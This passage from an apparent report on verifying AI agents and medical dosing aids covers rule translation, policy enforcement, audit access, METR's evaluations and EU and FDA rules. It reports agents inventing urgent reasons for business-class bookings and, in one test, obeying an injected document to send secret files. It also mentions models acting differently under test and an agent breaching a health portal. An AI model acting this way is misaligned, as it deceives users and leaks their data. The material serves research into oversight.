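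The checks raised the share of banking tasks that the model Gemma 4 completed correctly in all five attempts from 33% to 80%. On retail customer service tasks, they raised it only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures reflect both translation errors and the agent's own mistakes, so they don't show how accurate the translation was.

More direct measurements come from access rules, which govern who may read or change which data. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that translates such rules from English into code. Of the rules the system accepted, 95.3% compiled. The code passed 98.9% of negative tests, which normally check that it refuses forbidden requests, but only 82.2% of positive tests, which check that it allows permitted ones. The 98.9% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because code that refused everything would pass every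 negative test. The system also generated the tests, so a misreading of the English could affect both the code and its tests.

Translating the code back into English can reveal errors. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a language model compared each back-translated rule with the original sentence, alongside some simpler checks. With these checks, a person had to review only 10.5% of the sentences, but five of the 31 errors were missed.

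Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, also offer automatic translation from English into formal rules, but warn that it comes with no guarantee. They recommend checking that every requirement in the English text has at least one formal rule, and that every rule has a basis in the text. If their system intercepts every relevant action and records events correctly, it can guarantee that the agent follows the formal rules, but not that those rules express what the user meant.

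### Rules that a single tool call cannot settle

Even a correct translation may not be enough to decide whether a particular call is allowed. The table gives examples of what else a check may need.

| Rule | What the check needs besides the call |
|---|---|
| Check the distance before booking | A record of earlier calls |
| Book business class only for urgent trips | A correct reading of the user's request |
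| Don't email secrets to outsiders after reading an untrusted document | A record of what may have influenced the email |
| Book the trip the user asked for | The end of the run |
| Don't run a search that returns patients' names | The result of the search |
| Don't mislead the customer | The meaning of what the agent writes |

Software can enforce the first rule by recording earlier calls. The second is harder to enforce because the urgency of a trip is described in ordinary language. Without the checks, agents in the travel example often made up an urgent reason. MENTOR therefore uses a separate language model to read the request. If that model misreads it, the software still applies the correct rule, but with false information about the trip.

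For the rule about secrets, Palumbo and colleagues use software that records which earlier messages and files could have influenced each action. In five trials, an untrusted document contained instructions to send secret files to an outsider. The agent sent the files every time when it had only a written instruction not to leak data, and never when the software enforced the rule. But the software treats everything an agent has read as a possible influence on its next action, so it can also block harmless emails. On a larger set of tests, adding the checks cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

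No single call breaks a rule that the agent must book a trip, because the agent could always book it later. MENTOR reminds the agent of such duties and blocks it from finishing until it has fulfilled them all. After a set number of calls, MENTOR lets the agent stop anyway, so it can't guarantee that the agent will fulfil every duty.

The rule about patients' names depends on a result that doesn't exist when the software checks the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which rules can refer only to the results of earlier steps, so the user would have to forbid certain kinds of search and would need to know which searches return names. Alternatively, the software could let the search run and restrict what the agent does with the result.

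MENTOR cannot enforce the last rule, because it checks tool calls and not what the agent writes to people. An agent could still promise a refund even if MENTOR stopped it from issuing one.

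## Who is in a position to do the analysis?

A small company can train an agent, deploy it and set its limits by itself. A hospital that adopts a learned aid for insulin dosing depends on other people. A researcher designs the learning algorithm, a company uses it to train the aid, the hospital installs the aid, and doctors and nurses use it at the bedside. An independent assessor may examine it, and a regulator may have to approve it. Each of them sees different evidence:

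| Party | Deployment data | Model weights | Training process | Incident records | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside user | Their own patients | No | No | What they witness | Define harm and spot bad recommendations |
| Hospital | Yes | Rarely | What the developer discloses | Its own | Test and monitor the aid on its patients |
| Developer | What customers share | Yes | Yes | What customers report | Run safety tests, verify the network, retrain it |
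| Algorithm designer | No | No | The algorithm, but not how anyone used it | No | Prove a guarantee under stated assumptions |
| Assessor | By agreement | Sometimes | Sometimes | By agreement | Check the developer's claims |
| Regulator | What companies submit | Sometimes, on request | What companies submit | What companies and hospitals report | Compare products, demand evidence, stop sales |

No single party has all the information the analysis needs. The hospital has the data that matter most for its patients but usually can't inspect the network. The developer can inspect it but relies on its customers to learn what happens on the wards.

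### Moving the burden to the designer

Thomas and colleagues want the algorithm's designer to do most of the analysis. The Seldonian constraint applies to the algorithm rather than to any one policy, so the designer has to satisfy it before any user applies the algorithm to data. This helps because most users lack the designer's knowledge of statistics, and thousands of hospitals can rely on a proof that a few specialists have checked.

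On its website, the UMass group makes the same case in terms of blame. When a system misbehaves, the group wants researchers to ask how they could have designed the algorithm to let the user avoid the harm, rather than what the user did wrong. It argues that algorithms misbehave too often for a few irresponsible users to be the root cause. That frequency does suggest a widespread problem, but many users might be making the same mistakes when they collect data, and a better algorithm would not correct those.

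The designer can prove a guarantee without knowing the user's environment because the proof covers every environment in which its assumptions hold. The most important assumption is usually that the test data are independent samples of the conditions in which people will use the agent. The designer can't check this because they have never seen the data, and the user, who may have collected it, may not realise what independence requires.

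Suppose the dosing aid's developer tests it on 1,000 patient-days and finds low blood sugar on 30 of them. With a limit of 5% and δ at 5%, the exact test allows up to 38 such days, so the aid passes. But the days come from 100 patients who each stayed for ten days, and a patient who has one low day is more likely to have another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of records by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

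where *m* is the number of records per patient and *r* is the correlation between one patient's days. If *r* is 0.2, the 1,000 days are worth only about 357 independent ones. The highest rate that passes is then about 2.8%, so the aid's 3% fails. A nurse knows that patients stay for several days, and a statistician knows why that matters, but the test is valid only if one of them tells the other.

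Designers can turn some assumptions into questions that users can answer. The software could require a patient number with each record, so that it can account for several days from the same patient. It could ask whether anyone looked at the held-out data during training, and whether the agent will work on the same kind of ward. The user has to tell the developer how staff collected the data and which cases they left out. Users can't settle every assumption, though. Neither they nor the designers know whether next year's patients will resemble this year's, so somebody has to keep checking.

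Thomas and colleagues describe their methods as tools for researchers with medical expertise. They call their insulin experiment a proof of principle and say the algorithm is not meant for direct clinical use. But their framework does handle the statistics, the part most users would get wrong.

### Can an assessor work from inputs and outputs alone?

A hospital that can't judge a developer's claims may want an independent assessor to check them. How much the assessor can check depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds. With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each output. White-box access includes the weights and the ability to retrain the model. Outside-the-box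 access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

At the time, outside audits of the leading systems relied mainly on black-box access. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough because, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave. Suppose the dosing aid recommends a fatal dose if the patient's ten-digit record number is one particular number. A million random queries have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. A statistical test would correctly show that the failure is extremely rare, but somebody who knows the number could still use it to cause harm.

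An auditor with white-box access can search for such failures more directly, using gradients, which show how a small change to the input changes the output. The auditor can also retrain the model to see whether it still has abilities that its developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety measures.

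Black-box access also hides the system's parts from the auditor. If the dosing aid gives a safe answer, the auditor can't tell whether the model produced it or a filter corrected it, which matters if the hospital might later switch the filter off. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends simple queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages. The same tests work on any kind of model, auditors can repeat them easily, and the results show how the system behaves. The last advantage disappears if the developer gives the auditor a different version from the one it sells, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, claiming that there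 would always be better methods than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

The access an assessor needs depends on the guarantee. A safety test on held-out runs needs only black-box access, while a proof about every possible input needs the weights. Neither kind of access shows whether the test runs leaked into the training data or how many earlier versions failed the same test. An assessor needs the developer's records to find that out, so for a statistical guarantee, access to those records (called outside-the-box access) may be more useful than access to the weights.

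Developers worry that auditors could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that an auditor could run analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already visit nuclear facilities in person. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and suggests white-box access with comprehensive information for cases such as a sudden jump in a model's capabilities or a deployment decision that depends on the results.

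### What assessors could see in 2025 and 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment of the most capable AI systems as of December 2025. Most assessors had the same access as ordinary customers. Assessments were usually done only once, although companies often updated their systems afterwards. Assessments also seldom covered how a company makes safety decisions.

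Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, to the highest, where the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. They consider the first level the best that current practice has achieved, and the top two not yet feasible. They also want each finding to include the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse when those conditions change. A hospital could use such a finding much as it would use a declared operating domain.

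One proposal would leave most auditing to private organisations, because governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep up with the technology. Governments would set standards and punish negligent auditors. But private auditors may depend for income on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapse of Enron as a warning from financial auditing.

Access improved during 2026, at least for a few assessors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information. The companies could not veto the final report, but they could redact their own information, and any of them could have withdrawn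 without the public knowing. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions, such as which redactions to challenge.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence METR received for a separate review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. The evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An assessor with this material can check a developer's reasoning but still depends on the developer for the facts.

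In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so the company can't publish it all but can show it to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in the company's offices and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

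The first results show both the value of this access and its limits. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only public information would have found it hard to challenge the company on this point. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

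### Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside laboratories

All this access was voluntary, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to require it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every leading AI company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

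In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles: outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, compulsory risk assessments, limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI, and slower development at the frontier. Anthropic had asked for less in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

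Critics had already attacked the September version. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The comparison with banks is weak on this last point, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator's supervisors. The November proposal partly answers the objection, because a law could give evaluators that authority, but it would not by itself supply more qualified people or loosen their ties to the industry.

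Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can develop those standards, instead of relying on an evaluator's private judgement. METR's redacted report shows why such reliance is a concern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises an OpenAI framework for depending on measurement methods and assessor institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

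The political obstacles are also large. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". In September, Sacks had said that safety was up to developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

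Even if Congress adopted the whole plan, it would do little to help a hospital that uses a dosing aid. Evaluators inside a laboratory look mainly for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They don't know the hospital's patients, and many medical products come from companies that no such law would cover.

### How current rules divide the work

The EU AI Act of 2024 distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs certification by an outside body, as most dosing aids would.

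The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it and document how it was built. The instructions for the deployer must state how accurate the system is, which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous or less accurate, and, where appropriate, what input data it needs. The provider must give the full technical documentation to the authorities, but doesn't have to give it to the hospital deploying the system.

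A deployer such as a hospital must follow the instructions for using the system, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider.

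This division differs from the one Thomas and colleagues propose, in which the typical user applies a learning algorithm to their own data. If a hospital did this to build its own dosing aid, it would be the provider under the Act, with all the provider's duties. The algorithm's designer might have none, even after taking on the mathematical burden. The Act requires suppliers of tools and components to agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs, but exempts those who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence.

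These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set their start date as 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year. Until they apply, a hospital relies mainly on the existing EU rules for medical devices, which require an outside body to review most software of this kind before sale.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty's scope is unclear and companies may report too little. OpenAI did not report one incident in May 2026, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian health portal in June. A regulator that depends on companies' reports can't analyse incidents that companies don't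 report.

The EU Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects, including those caused by updates or learning under the manufacturer's control. An injured patient with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive therefore puts pressure on the manufacturer, which can see the weights and training records, but a patient can use it only after an injury.

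In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Since 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan can provide for different changes at different hospitals.

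The manufacturer tests each update, and the FDA judges in advance whether the tests are good enough. This suits an agent that keeps learning, as long as the plan also limits the total error over all the updates. US hospitals must tell the manufacturer about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and must also report the deaths to the FDA.

### A hospital adopts a dosing aid

Suppose a hospital is offered the dosing aid that had low blood sugar on 30 of 1,000 test days. The developer says it is 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Before this tells the hospital anything about its own patients, several people have to supply facts:

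| Fact | Who can supply it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a low day, and how many are acceptable | Doctors, nurses and patients | The guarantee limits the wrong thing |
| What the statistical test assumes | The algorithm's designer | Nobody knows what to check |
| Where the test data came from, and how many versions failed | The developer | A bad version may have passed by luck |
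| Whether the installed version is the one tested | The developer | The result belongs to a different policy |
| Which patients will use the aid, and how staff work | The hospital | The 3% may not apply there |
| What staff will do if the aid is switched off | The hospital | Nobody can stop using it safely |
| Whether the developer's answers are true | An independent assessor | The hospital has to take them on trust |
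| What harm has occurred elsewhere | The developer and the regulator | The hospital repeats a known failure |

Some of these facts are useful only in combination. Suppose the developer's test patients wore sensors that took a reading every five minutes, while the hospital measures blood sugar four times a day at regular intervals. If a patient's blood sugar is low for one hour at a random time, the hospital has a one in six chance of noticing. If this happened on 12% of days, the hospital's records would show it on only about 2%, and the hospital would think the aid was doing better than promised. To spot the problem, someone has to compare the developer's measurement schedule with the hospital's. The aid may also recommend worse doses when it has fewer readings.

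The measured rate also depends on staff. If a pharmacist at the test hospital reviewed every recommended dose and prevented half the days of low blood sugar, the 3% is the rate for the aid and the pharmacist together. The aid alone would cause low blood sugar on 6% of days, which is over the limit. A hospital with no pharmacist at night needs to know this before it buys the aid, but the developer may not have thought to record it.

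The hospital can begin with a silent trial, in which the aid recommends doses but staff give their usual ones. This will show whether the aid receives the data it needs and how often it disagrees with the doctors. It can't show how often the aid's doses would cause low blood sugar, because no patient receives them. Reweighting the records to estimate this would require knowing how likely the doctors were to choose each dose, which nobody has written down.

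The hospital therefore needs a trial in which staff use the aid under close supervision. If the true rate is 3%, a trial with 1,000 independent days has about a 94% chance of confirming that the rate is below 5%. But days within the same stay are correlated, so with ten-day stays and the same correlation as before, the hospital needs about 2,800 patient-days for the same chance. This takes about three months with 30 patients using the aid at any time, and a year and a half with five. If the developer updates the aid during the trial, the hospital has to start again.

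Small hospitals could pool their results and share the cost of a statistician. But a pooled test limits only the average across the hospitals. If the aid caused low blood sugar on 3% of days at nine equally large hospitals and 12% at a tenth, the average would be 3.9%, and the aid would probably pass with enough data. The tenth hospital would have to look at its own results to discover its higher rate.
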